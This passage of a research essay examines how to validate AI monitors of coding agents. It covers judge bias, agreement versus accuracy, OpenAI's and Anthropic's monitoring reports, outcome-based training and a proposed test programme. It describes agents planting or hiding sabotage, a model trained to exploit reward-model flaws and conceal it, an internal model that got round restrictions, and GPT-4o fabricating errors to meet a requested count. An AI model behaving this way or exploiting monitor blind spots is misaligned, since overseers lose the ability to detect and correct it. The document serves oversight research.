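Nobody trained these judges to copy forensic examiners or security reviewers. The studies therefore show that AI judges can be biased, but not that imitating biased experts caused the bias. At least three other explanations are possible.

One possible source of these biases is the pretraining text. People defer to experts and stick to first impressions, and their writing reflects this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests this idea across 32 biases. The researchers finetuned the same pretrained models several times with different random seeds, then checked whether models with the same pretraining or the same instruction data had similar biases. They concluded that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Sonnet's greater deference to a domain expert than to another AI judge also fits, since models would learn that ranking from human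 writing.

Another possible cause is training on human preferences, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what people liked. If raters like answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) tests Qwen and Llama models on the same estimation questions before and after instruction tuning. This kind of comparison could help because it isolates what the later training adds, though it doesn't show which part of that training is responsible.

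The third is deference to instructions. Developers train models to do what the operator's instructions imply, and a note in those instructions looks like something the operator wants the model to use. Brown and colleagues found that their strongest note had nearly twice the effect in the instructions (77% of the remaining error types) as in the middle of the transcript (43%). But the effect in the transcript was still large, so deference to instructions is unlikely to be the only cause.

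These explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told six models that a passage contained a specific number of errors and asked them to find the errors. When the stated number rose by four, the GPT and Claude models reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors, while the two Gemini models reported about 0.2 more. In one passage, GPT-4o reached the requested six by listing one real error and five that weren't errors. Yang points out that anchoring, copying the number and following instructions would all produce this pattern.

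Imitation could make such biases worse, but it could also reduce them. If reviewers never saw the irrelevant information, their verdicts won't depend on it, and a model trained on those verdicts might learn to ignore it. An experiment could separate the two possibilities:

1. Researchers collect transcripts with known answers and write an irrelevant note for each, such as a claim that a colleague flagged this agent last week. They assign the notes at random, so that they carry no information about the right verdict.
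2. Two randomly chosen reviewers judge each transcript. Only one of them reads the note.
3. Engineers train two monitors from the same starting model, on the same transcripts and the same notes. One monitor learns the verdicts of the reviewers who read the notes, and the other learns the verdicts of those who didn't.
4. The researchers test both monitors and the starting model on new transcripts, with and without notes.

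Suppose adding a note changes 20% of the starting model's verdicts. If it changes 30% for the monitor trained on the influenced reviewers and 5% for the other monitor, then imitation can both teach the bias and remove it. If it changes 20% for all three, the bias was already in the starting model and training on the reviewers' verdicts didn't affect it. The researchers could also leave the notes out of the training data, as most companies' records would, to test whether influenced verdicts still do harm when the monitor can't see what influenced them.

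About 200 test transcripts per monitor would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% rate from a 20% rate. The engineers would need to train each monitor several times, though, because chance differences between training runs can also shift a model's biases. The main expense would be paying reviewers to judge enough transcripts for training.

Monitors would be easy to test, because a model can judge the same case again without remembering it. The researchers who retested fingerprint examiners waited months between tests. Brown and colleagues ran about 70,000 judgements and could compare each judge with itself on every transcript. Researchers can also run a monitor ten times on the same case without a note to see how much its verdict varies by chance, which would not work with a person who recognises the case on the second attempt. A company loses this advantage if it trains the monitor on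 the test transcripts or lets it keep records from one case to the next.

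## Does agreement with human reviewers show that a monitor is accurate?

The easiest way to check a monitor is to compare its verdicts with those the company's human reviewers have already recorded. The monitor's agreement is how often its verdicts match theirs. Agreement is the same as accuracy if the reviewers are always right, but if they make mistakes, a worse monitor can have higher agreement than a better one.

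Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain sabotage. A human reviewer catches 60 of the 100 and raises no false alarms. Monitor A flags the same 60. Monitor B flags those 60 and 30 more that also contain sabotage. The company doesn't know where the sabotage is, so it treats the reviewer's verdicts as the right answers. Monitor A matches her on every transcript. Monitor B differs from her on 30, so its agreement is 97%, and the company counts the 30 extra transcripts it correctly flagged as false alarms.

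Two more monitors make the problem clearer. Monitor C flags all 60 transcripts the reviewer flagged, plus 30 harmless ones she didn't. Monitor D flags 57 of her 60 and nothing else.

| | Agreement with the reviewer | False alarms on the company's books | Real false alarms | Sabotage caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 60 of 100 |
| Monitor B | 97% | 30 | 0 | 90 of 100 |
| Monitor C | 97% | 30 | 30 | 60 of 100 |
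| Monitor D | 99.7% | 0 | 0 | 57 of 100 |

B catches by far the most sabotage, but it agrees with the reviewers less often than D, which catches the least, and only as often as C, whose extra flags are all mistakes. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, gives the same ranking, with A at 1, D at 0.97, and B and C both at 0.78.

A little algebra shows what is missing. Let $e$ be the share of transcripts the reviewer gets wrong, $d$ the share on which the monitor disagrees with her, and $x$ the share on which it disagrees with her and she is wrong. With only two possible verdicts, a monitor that disagrees with a wrong reviewer must be right. The monitor therefore makes two kinds of mistake. It repeats some of hers, which is $e - x$, and it departs from some of her correct verdicts, which is $d - x$:

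$$\text{monitor's error rate} = e + d - 2x$$

The reviewer missed 40 transcripts in 1,000, so $e$ is 4%, and $d$ is 3% for both B and C. B's error rate is 1% because it is right every time it disagrees with the reviewer, while C's is 7% because it is wrong every time it disagrees. The company can work out only $d$ from the agreement score.

However, agreement can show that a monitor catches at least as much sabotage as the reviewer does, provided that everything she flags really is sabotage and the monitor flags all of it. If she misses most sabotage, the monitor may miss most of it too.

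### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use, and said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had run for five months and reviewed tens of millions of transcripts. No real conversation had triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 had triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff had deliberately provoked the agents as a test. The monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately.

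That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 transcripts, which could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Of these figures, only the employee reports give evidence about what the monitor misses, and they measure its agreement with employees. The monitor catches at least as much as employees report, but that may not be much if, as GovAI warns, employees catch only the obvious cases.

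Suppose the agents misbehave 100 times, 20 times blatantly and 80 times subtly. Employees report ten of the blatant cases, perhaps because something broke on their screens. The monitor flags all 20 blatant cases and eight of the subtle ones. It has flagged every case that employees reported and 18 that they didn't, but it has missed 72% of the misbehaviour.

The number of reports matters too, as it did with Houston's mock cases. Even if the reports were representative, a monitor that flagged all ten out of ten could still miss up to about 26% of cases.

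Several points count in OpenAI's favour. The comparison could have shown that the monitor missed things employees had noticed unaided, which would have made it plainly inadequate. OpenAI also says, as IT Brief UK reports, that the monitor found additional incidents that might otherwise have escaped notice. If human reviewers confirmed them, the monitor is more like B than A, and a count of the confirmed ones would raise the floor. The monitor also reads the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI expects that for now an agent planning something subtle would usually reveal it there. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about cases nobody has observed. No company has ground truth for its real traffic, and as far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about this kind of monitoring.

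OpenAI's deliberate provocations could provide better evidence than the employee reports. Staff who stage an attack know it is there, so the share of successful staged attacks that set off an alert is the monitor's detection rate, at least for attacks of that kind.

Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of the attacks that reach them, the whole system catches about 50% of attacks. GovAI therefore wants companies to report the share of attacks that reach human review, how much of the agents' output they monitor, and how long detection takes.

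In July 2026, after an internal model had got round its restrictions, OpenAI tested its rebuilt safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones and missed only actions it judged low-severity (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*). This is better evidence than agreement with employees, but it covers only misbehaviour that somebody had already noticed.

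Outside researchers Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that a monitor OpenAI formerly used in production missed anywhere from under 1% to 23% of attacks, depending on how they produced the test transcripts. A perfect record on employee reports is consistent with any miss rate in that range.

### How well do people review AI?

If people rarely missed AI misbehaviour, a monitor that agreed with them would rarely miss it either. The available studies don't measure how often people miss sabotage in transcripts, but they give some reason to doubt that people are reliable.

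In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether researchers could find what was wrong with a model. They had trained it to do whatever it had been taught would earn high scores from reward models. A reward model scores answers during training. Developers train it to imitate people's ratings, so it is itself a copy of human judgement. Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They used made-up documents to teach the model about these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. It then exploited the other five without further training.

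Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours they discovered what it had learned about reward models. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. After more than 70 hours, that team had identified less than 15% of the behaviours and had not found their cause.

The three successful teams seem to have succeeded because they had the training data. All three found the made-up documents, which were about one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received, and one team never used the model's weights. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a real hidden objective might leave no such documents behind, so the exercise may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data. It may also have been unrealistically hard for the team that lacked the data, because the model was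 trained not to reveal its objective.

A person who reviews transcripts is in roughly the fourth team's position, since she sees what the model writes and does but not how it was trained. She also has far less time, and usually no particular reason to suspect a problem. But her job is easier in one respect. She has to spot a harmful act, which is in the transcript if it happened, whereas the fourth team had to infer an objective from many odd but harmless habits. One team's failure is also too little evidence to estimate a miss rate. Still, it shows the danger of treating human conclusions as correct when measuring accuracy, because an automated auditing agent that also found nothing would have agreed perfectly with the fourth team.

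People can also become more confident in an AI's mistakes by checking them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The experiment went like this:

1. The participant said how likely she thought each answer was.
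2. She saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities.
3. She spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
4. She gave her final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, but these didn't help. Participants with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting all of its answers without doing any research.

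On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after trying to verify it, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Many seem to have treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who found nothing disputing a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Some extra confidence is reasonable if an answer is right three times out of four and a search turns up nothing against it. But people who weigh their findings correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers, and these participants gained confidence. This was probably partly because the subject matter was difficult. Experts judged that, for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

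Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model before answering. Longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers, though the length itself may have done no harm, since hard questions probably also led to longer conversations. These results suggest that participants answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy raises scores, but it provides no check on the model when the model can answer questions that the person can't.

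The participants were laypeople working with an old model, and experienced security reviewers would surely do better on code. Still, a reviewer who reads a monitor's explanation before she opens the transcript is in a similar position to theirs. If the monitor's flags are right 75% of the time and she accepts every one, the company will measure 100% agreement on flagged transcripts. That figure would reflect her deference to the monitor rather than its accuracy, which is another reason to record her verdict before she sees the monitor's.

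### How researchers usually validate AI judges

Medicine should be one of the more careful fields, because mistakes can hurt patients. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used AI models to grade other models' medical work. The median study had two human evaluators, and 13 studies (26.5%) had none. Among those with at least one, the median was three. A few had many more, including one that recruited 262 physicians. Of the 49 studies, 36 reported no test for any kind of bias.

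The judges agreed with people most on structured tasks such as checking clinical documentation, where agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. On complex reasoning it ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, though the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the judges were bad. In one large project, a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians about as much (0.47) as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.43). That is a reason to think the panel could stand in for a clinician, but it doesn't show how often either is right.

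Li and colleagues are especially worried about what they call shared ignorance. If a judge and the model it grades were trained on similar text, they probably have the same gaps, for example about rare diseases. The judge then misses the model's errors, and the two appear to agree. In 27 of the studies, every judge was an OpenAI GPT model. Human experts are supposed to catch the errors such a judge misses, but two or three experts can't provide much protection, particularly if they trained in similar places.

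Human experts can share mistakes too, as the corn judges did. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education research, in which the people labelling classroom videos all count a student as engaged only if she raises her hand. A model trained on their labels will miss students who are engaged but quiet. If the researchers validate the model against more labels from the same people, it will score well by repeating their mistake. A better model that counted the quiet students as engaged would score lower, as Monitor B did.

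Human verdicts can also be too inconsistent to serve as an answer key. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare pairs of chatbot answers, with different students seeing the same pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. The best AI judge's verdicts conflicted on 25% of the hard pairs when the order changed, but this comparison favors the AI because one model should be more consistent than two different people.

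Feng and colleagues tested six models trained specifically as judges and found that five were more consistent than the models they were built from. The sixth was less consistent, which they attribute to biases in its training data. This explanation is plausible, but they support it only with examples of biased human labels, not an experiment.

The correct answers used to score a monitor can also depend on which reviewers are counted. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from datasets of the kind developers use to train chatbots. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those flips may just reflect the smaller number of raters. Even so, removing raters could noticeably change a monitor's agreement score without any change in the monitor.

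### When agreement is worth measuring

Measuring agreement is most useful for finding transcripts to reread. Monitor B and the reviewer disagree on 30 transcripts out of 1,000. If a competent third person rereads those 30 and finds sabotage in all of them, the company learns that B is more accurate than the reviewer. It doesn't need to reread the other 970 for this comparison, because B and the reviewer are either both right or both wrong on each of them. In the earlier notation, the monitor's error rate minus the reviewer's is $d - 2x$, and the company can find $x$ by rereading the disagreements. The monitor makes fewer errors than the reviewer if it is right in more than half of their disagreements.

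The third person shouldn't know which verdict came from the monitor, just as a second fingerprint examiner shouldn't know the first one's conclusion. She also needs to be better at the job than the reviewer, or at least have more time. If she misses the same things the reviewer does, she will also mistake B's correct alarms for false ones.

Rereading only the disagreements makes B and the reviewer look better at catching sabotage than they are. The company now knows of 90 acts of sabotage. B caught all of them, so its detection rate appears to be 100% and the reviewer's 67%. The true rates are 90% and 60%, because ten more acts of sabotage are among the 910 transcripts that both passed. If the company rereads a random 100 of those, there is about a 69% chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten, and the person rereading it could still miss the sabotage.

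A second reviewer who works independently can help estimate how much sabotage goes undetected. Suppose one reviewer catches 60 acts of sabotage, another catches 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If she catches 60% of everything, her 60 imply a total of 100. Together they have found 80, so both have missed about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

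This calculation works only if the acts one reviewer catches are no easier than the rest for the other to catch. Suppose that neither reviewer can recognise 40 of the 100 acts, and that each independently catches three-quarters of the other 60. Each finds 45, with about 34 in common, so the calculation gives a total of about 60 and leaves out the 40 that neither can recognise. The same calculation applied to OpenAI's employee reports would put the monitor's detection rate at 100%, because the monitor flagged everything the employees reported.

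Reviewers' agreement with one another also helps readers interpret the monitor's score, so Li and colleagues advise reporting that agreement first. They suggest adding experts until the agreement figure stops changing much. They also recommend settling disagreements by structured discussion instead of a majority vote, and treating any that persist as real uncertainty.

Thomas and colleagues criticise researchers who discuss disagreements until agreement passes some threshold and don't record how they resolved them. Such discussion can force a consensus on ambiguous cases. For example, a transcript can show that an agent deleted a test, but it may be impossible to tell from it whether the agent was hiding a fault or tidying up. Thomas and colleagues would treat low agreement as a reason to find out where people differ and whether the definitions are at fault. Doing this for a monitor requires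 keeping each reviewer's original verdict. If reviewers disagree about deleted tests, a clearer rule about them would probably help the company more than a better monitor.

Agreement is much more informative when the company knows how accurate the reviewer is. Suppose she caught 95% of the sabotage in a test with known answers, with no false alarms, and the monitor flags 98% of what she flags in ordinary work. The monitor then catches at least 93% of sabotage (0.95 × 0.98), provided that sabotage is no harder for her to spot in ordinary work than in the test. If she had caught 60%, the monitor would be sure to catch only 59% with the same agreement. A company that has tested its reviewer this way already has transcripts with known answers, so it should run the monitor on them too.

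## Can a monitor be trained on outcomes instead of on experts?

A company that has transcripts with known answers can use them to train a monitor as well as to test one. The monitor then learns to predict what turned out to be true, so nobody's opinion has to serve as the label. In Goldberg's study, weights fitted to the patients' diagnoses did much better than models of the psychologists, which gives some idea of the possible gain. Medicine also has the best recent evidence, because hospitals record both what doctors concluded and what happened to the patient.

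### Pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from knee damage that the radiologists' grading scale misses. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and researchers developed it decades ago on white British patients.

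*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses 2021 work by Pierson and colleagues as its case study. They tested these explanations on 4,172 patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained among 1,295 patients held out from training after adjusting for either the radiologists' grade or the network's prediction.

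| Adjustment | Remaining gap, on a 100-point pain scale | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The estimates are rough (3–16% for the grade and 33–56% for the network), but the ranges don't overlap. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the grading scale leaves out. A network trained to copy the grades would probably have left it out too, no matter how many radiologists had supplied the grades.

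The network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. This counts against the explanation that it might have recognised patients' race and simply predicted more pain for Black patients. *Reading Race* (2021) found that image models can recognise race from X-rays, including X-rays of limbs. The training data mattered as well as the target. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size.

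Pain is an imperfect target because it depends on many things besides the knee. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Using its predictions instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%, but nobody has shown that surgery would help those patients. Nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses, either.

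A later study of X-rays from the same project makes that last gap in knowledge look worse. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how researchers trained networks to "predict" from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) gives their scores as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks were probably picking up differences between X-ray machines and clinics, and when the researchers blocked one such shortcut, the networks used another. Two of these researchers had earlier trained their own network to predict knee pain, in Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, so they are not hostile to the method. Pierson's team looked for such shortcuts and found none, but the beer result shows how hard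 they are to rule out.

A monitor could take a similar shortcut. If engineers write all their sabotage transcripts on one test server, a monitor can get every label right by recognising the server.

The choice of outcome can also do harm. *Enabling Fairness* mentions an algorithm that may have put Black patients at a disadvantage by using health costs to decide who needed extra care. Costs measure the care people receive, and two equally sick patients can receive different amounts.

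### Heart recordings in 2026

Two of the knee researchers have since tried a more objective outcome. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, linked heart recordings (ECGs) from a Swedish region to death certificates and trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. Doctors usually judge this risk by how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The researchers tested the network on patients whose data they had left untouched until the journal provisionally accepted the paper. In the group it flagged as high-risk, 7.0% died suddenly each year, compared with 4.6% of patients whose hearts pumped poorly. The usual measure had not flagged 86.1% of the network's group. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the network itself was ordinary: "What is interesting is the data it's learned from."

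Death certificates can be wrong, for instance when someone dies at home of a stroke and a doctor blames the heart. So Obermeyer and colleagues tested the network on cases from a Taiwanese hospital, where staff had investigated why each patient's heart stopped. On the same scale as the beer networks, it scored 0.767 at identifying patients whose hearts later stopped because of a faulty rhythm. It scored only 0.582 at identifying those whose hearts stopped for other reasons, such as lung failure. If it had learned the certificates' mistakes, it should have done well on both. A company that doubts its outcome labels could run a similar test by thoroughly investigating a few dozen incidents and checking which kinds its monitor detects.

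*A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between training on outcomes and copying experts. The researchers collected 540,372 emergency ECGs and trained a network on those from 70% of the patients. The heart attack labels came from what doctors found when they threaded a catheter into the patient's arteries to look for blockages. The researchers then tested the network on Brazilian ECGs that people had labelled for one type of heart attack. It did better than a network trained on the Brazilian labels, even though both were scored against those labels. Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that a model trained on human labels can at best match the highest human level, while a model trained on objective outcomes can exceed it.

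This comparison doesn't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. The two networks were trained on different patients as well as different labels, and the Swedish label for this type of heart attack was a diagnosis made at discharge, so it wasn't purely objective either. The team also had a cardiologist review ten Brazilian ECGs that the network had confidently classified as heart attacks but that were labeled otherwise. Eight showed the classic pattern, which suggests that their labels were wrong. But the cardiologist knew the network's prediction and might have found fewer without it.

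### The argument for supervising process

In 2022 Ought, a non-profit that built AI tools for reasoning, argued that developers should supervise how an AI system works and not the results it gets. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. For many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, the outcome comes too late to train on, or never comes.
2. Where developers do have a measure of the outcome, a capable enough system will eventually find ways to raise the measure without doing what they wanted.
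3. People can break these tasks into short steps that each make sense on their own, and can demonstrate or judge each step.
4. The steps are the right ones, so a system that does each of them well will reach a good result.

The first premise holds for much sabotage, since some of it will never come to light. The second is a weaker objection to monitors than to agents. A monitor that reads a finished transcript can't change whether an engineer planted sabotage in it, so it can game that label only through shortcuts like the test server. But if the label is "nobody reported an incident", an agent that hides its damage well will get it.

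The fourth premise assumes that the human process is sound. Ought writes that people trust the result of a good process because of the reasoning behind it, "not because we've observed final results for very similar tasks". Its examples include the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, and the dating of stone tools by magnetic minerals in the surrounding sediment. But people had tested the pieces of both processes. Engineers had tested the telescope's parts on the ground, and geologists had dated the reversals of the Earth's magnetic field by other methods.

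A firearms examiner also follows a sequence of steps, but nobody can tell from her notes whether she judged the decisive one correctly. Even if the corn judges had demonstrated every step of their inspection, a model trained on those demonstrations would have barely predicted the yield. Ought calls its own sample procedure for reviewing medical studies "far from a great process", but it doesn't explain how anyone could tell whether a better-looking procedure was accurate without checking some results.

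The best-known experimental support for supervising process comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model on human labels for each step of a solution and another on whether the final answer was right. When each model picked the most promising of many attempted solutions to a problem, the one trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the one trained on answers 72.4%. AI has long since moved past those problems, but the experiment still illustrates well when process supervision works. A line of algebra is right or wrong, so anyone competent can check its label by redoing the line. Every problem also had a known answer, so the researchers could tell that the step labels had helped. Neither check is available for a firearms examiner's opinion that two marks agree, unless somebody already knows which gun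 made them.

### Copy the checklist, fit the verdict

Engineers can use both experts and outcomes to train a monitor. If Dawes is right that people know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find, a company can copy its reviewer's list of things to inspect and use cases with known answers to train the monitor to combine them into a verdict.

Suppose her checklist includes edits to the tests and needless access to passwords, and she treats both as equally alarming. In transcripts with known answers, agents edit the tests in 30% of the sabotage cases and 25% of the harmless ones. They access passwords needlessly in 20% of the sabotage cases and 1% of the harmless ones. An edit to the tests should multiply the odds of sabotage by only 1.2, while needless password access should multiply them by 20. The monitor can record which items appear in each transcript, and a simple formula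 fitted to the known answers can supply the weights. With 20 items, a few hundred cases might be enough, far fewer than a network would need to learn from raw transcripts.

A monitor restricted to the experts' list ignores any warning sign that isn't on it. In the knee study, the radiologists' grade and the other features they commonly record accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. A formula restricted to those features would have lost the other 27%. Pierson's team used the experts' list more loosely, by training the network to predict 19 of the radiologists' scores as well as the pain. This steered it towards medically meaningful patterns without confining it to them.

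Ought describes a similar compromise for a search engine. People design the questions to ask about each result, and engineers fit only the final weights to users' ratings. Ought warns that if engineers then train the whole system on the final score, the components lose their separate meanings. In a monitor, the "password access" item might come to mean whatever happened to predict sabotage in the training data, and a person reading the monitor's report would no longer know what a tick beside it meant.

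### Outcomes that the work produces anyway

Known answers are scarce, but software development constantly produces outcomes of a sort, because tests pass or fail and teams merge a change or abandon it. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, used these outcomes at Meta to improve the prompt of an AI judge that reviews code written by agents. The method works like this:

1. A second model, the teacher, reads everything the judge will see and also the outcome.
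2. If the teacher can explain the outcome from the code, it keeps the label and writes down the explanation. If it can't, it usually withholds the label.
3. The judge reviews the remaining changes. Where it disagrees with a label, another model compares its reasoning with the teacher's explanation and rewrites the prompt.
4. The cycle repeats up to five times, and a separate set of changes decides which prompt to keep.

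The researchers first tried the loop without the teacher, on tasks where hidden tests supplied reliable labels and the judge could see a correct solution. On 85 new tasks, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with the tests rose from 0.36 to 0.60, a large gain, though only 13 of those tasks were failures.

Without the correct solution to compare against, the teacher could not explain 12 of 13 failures, because the code looked fine. Two teams of engineers reviewed 25 such failures without knowing the outcome. One team failed to call 23 of them incorrect, and the other failed to call 22 incorrect. A judge trained to copy those engineers would have passed nearly all of these failures. But outcome labels couldn't have helped much, because the evidence wasn't in what the judge could read. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that when the teacher withholds many labels, the judge needs better information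 more than a better prompt.

When the researchers deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels on one agent's changes, withholding the labels that the teacher rated doubtful only reduced the share of wrong labels from 25% to 20%. The teacher kept 19 of the 22 bad changes that the researchers had relabelled as good. They had designed it to protect good changes, and say that a different prompt could shift the balance. That balance would be dangerous in a monitor, because successful sabotage is a bad change that looks good and is labelled good.

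A judge trained on which changes a team merged is still copying human reviewers, though less directly, because people decide what to merge. If they merged hidden sabotage, the judge will learn to approve more of it. The labels also go out of date. After retraining, the judge's agreement with merge decisions rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes, but fell from 0.50 to −0.02 on 16 changes from an older version of the workflow. These samples are too small to estimate the size of the effect.

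### Mechanical checks

Some questions need no expert and no training, because a program can answer them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) is about translating mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the translated theorem has the same meaning as the one in the textbook. Mei and Douglas therefore have AI models compare the two versions, and they add mechanical checks. One check evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points and rejects the translation if they differ. Another looks for theorems that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other.

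In a test on 471 statements, 289 of them wrong, GPT-5.5 alone accepted 28 of the wrong ones (9.7%) and the combined method accepted five (1.7%). But the combined method also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. Letting any one check reject a statement catches more errors but also flags more correct statements, so part of the gain comes from strictness. Strictness doesn't explain all of it, because another method that used only AI judgement flagged even more correct statements (54.4%) and still accepted ten wrong ones. The combined method also included an extra AI reading, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the mechanical checks.

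A monitor can use checks like these whenever an agent makes a claim about a computer. If the agent reports that the tests passed, a program can restore the original tests and run them again.

### Which truth is available

How far a company can do without expert labels depends on when, if ever, it can learn the right answer.

| When the answer is available | Example | What to build the monitor from |
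|---|---|---|
| At once | Did the tests really pass? | A mechanical check |
| Later | Did this change open a security hole? | Outcomes, corrected for what nobody found |
| From the start, because a tester planted it | Does this staged transcript contain sabotage? | Known answers, with the expert's checklist |
| Never | Was the agent's advice honest? | Experts' verdicts |

Answers that arrive later are the most treacherous, because they are one-sided. Finding a security hole proves that the change was bad, but finding none doesn't prove that it was good. Let $c$ be the chance that an act of sabotage ever comes to light. If nobody reports sabotage that didn't happen, a monitor trained on the discoveries learns

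$$P(\text{discovered} \mid \text{transcript}) = c \times P(\text{sabotage} \mid \text{transcript})$$

If $c$ is the same for all sabotage, this does little harm. Every score is too low by the same factor, so the monitor still ranks the transcripts correctly and the company can lower its alarm threshold. But suppose clumsy sabotage is discovered 60% of the time and careful sabotage 2% of the time. If two transcripts, one clumsy and one careful, are equally likely to contain sabotage, the clumsy one will score 30 times as high as the careful one.

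How hard people look also affects $c$. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely as Swedish ones to have a dangerous heart rhythm on record, perhaps because American hospitals have a financial reason to document it. A company that investigates one team's incidents more thoroughly than another's will train its monitor to rate the first team's agents as worse. If the company blocks every change the monitor flags, it will never see what those changes would have done.

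Imitation is the only option for the two kinds of question in the bottom row of the table. Some are about what the company wants, such as whether an agent may read a colleague's calendar to schedule a meeting. The people responsible for the policy decide the answer, so the monitor should copy their considered verdicts. Other questions have a true answer that nobody can find out. If a research agent advises against an experiment and the company drops it, nobody learns whether the experiment would have worked or whether the agent believed its own advice. A monitor for such cases can only copy how experts would judge the advice, including their mistakes.

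## What tests should a copied monitor pass?

Nobody can check a monitor's verdict on a question whose answer never comes to light. But a company can stage plenty of cases whose answers it does know, and the monitor's results on those are the best guide it has to the rest. For a monitor built from the security reviewer's checklist, a test programme might look like this:

1. Give the monitor transcripts with known answers, some harmless and some with planted sabotage, and count misses and false alarms separately. Otherwise the company has only the reviewer's reputation to go on.
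2. Give the reviewer the same transcripts. If she catches sabotage that the monitor misses, something got lost in the copying. If both miss it, her procedure is the problem.
3. Break the results down by kind of sabotage and by difficulty, because a good average can hide a kind that the monitor never catches.
4. Run each transcript with and without irrelevant context, such as a note that a colleague flagged this agent last week. This exposes contextual bias.
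5. Run each transcript several times with nothing changed, to measure noise. If 4% of verdicts change between identical runs and 15% change when the note is added, the note probably accounts for about 11 points.
6. Report "unclear" verdicts separately, so that the monitor can't improve its score by abstaining, as firearms examiners can.
7. Slip planted transcripts into live traffic, as the Houston laboratory does with mock cases. A monitor may do well in the laboratory and badly with the instructions and data it gets in daily use.
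8. Follow each planted transcript to the person who decides what to do about it, as GovAI recommends, because a flag is useless if nobody acts on it.
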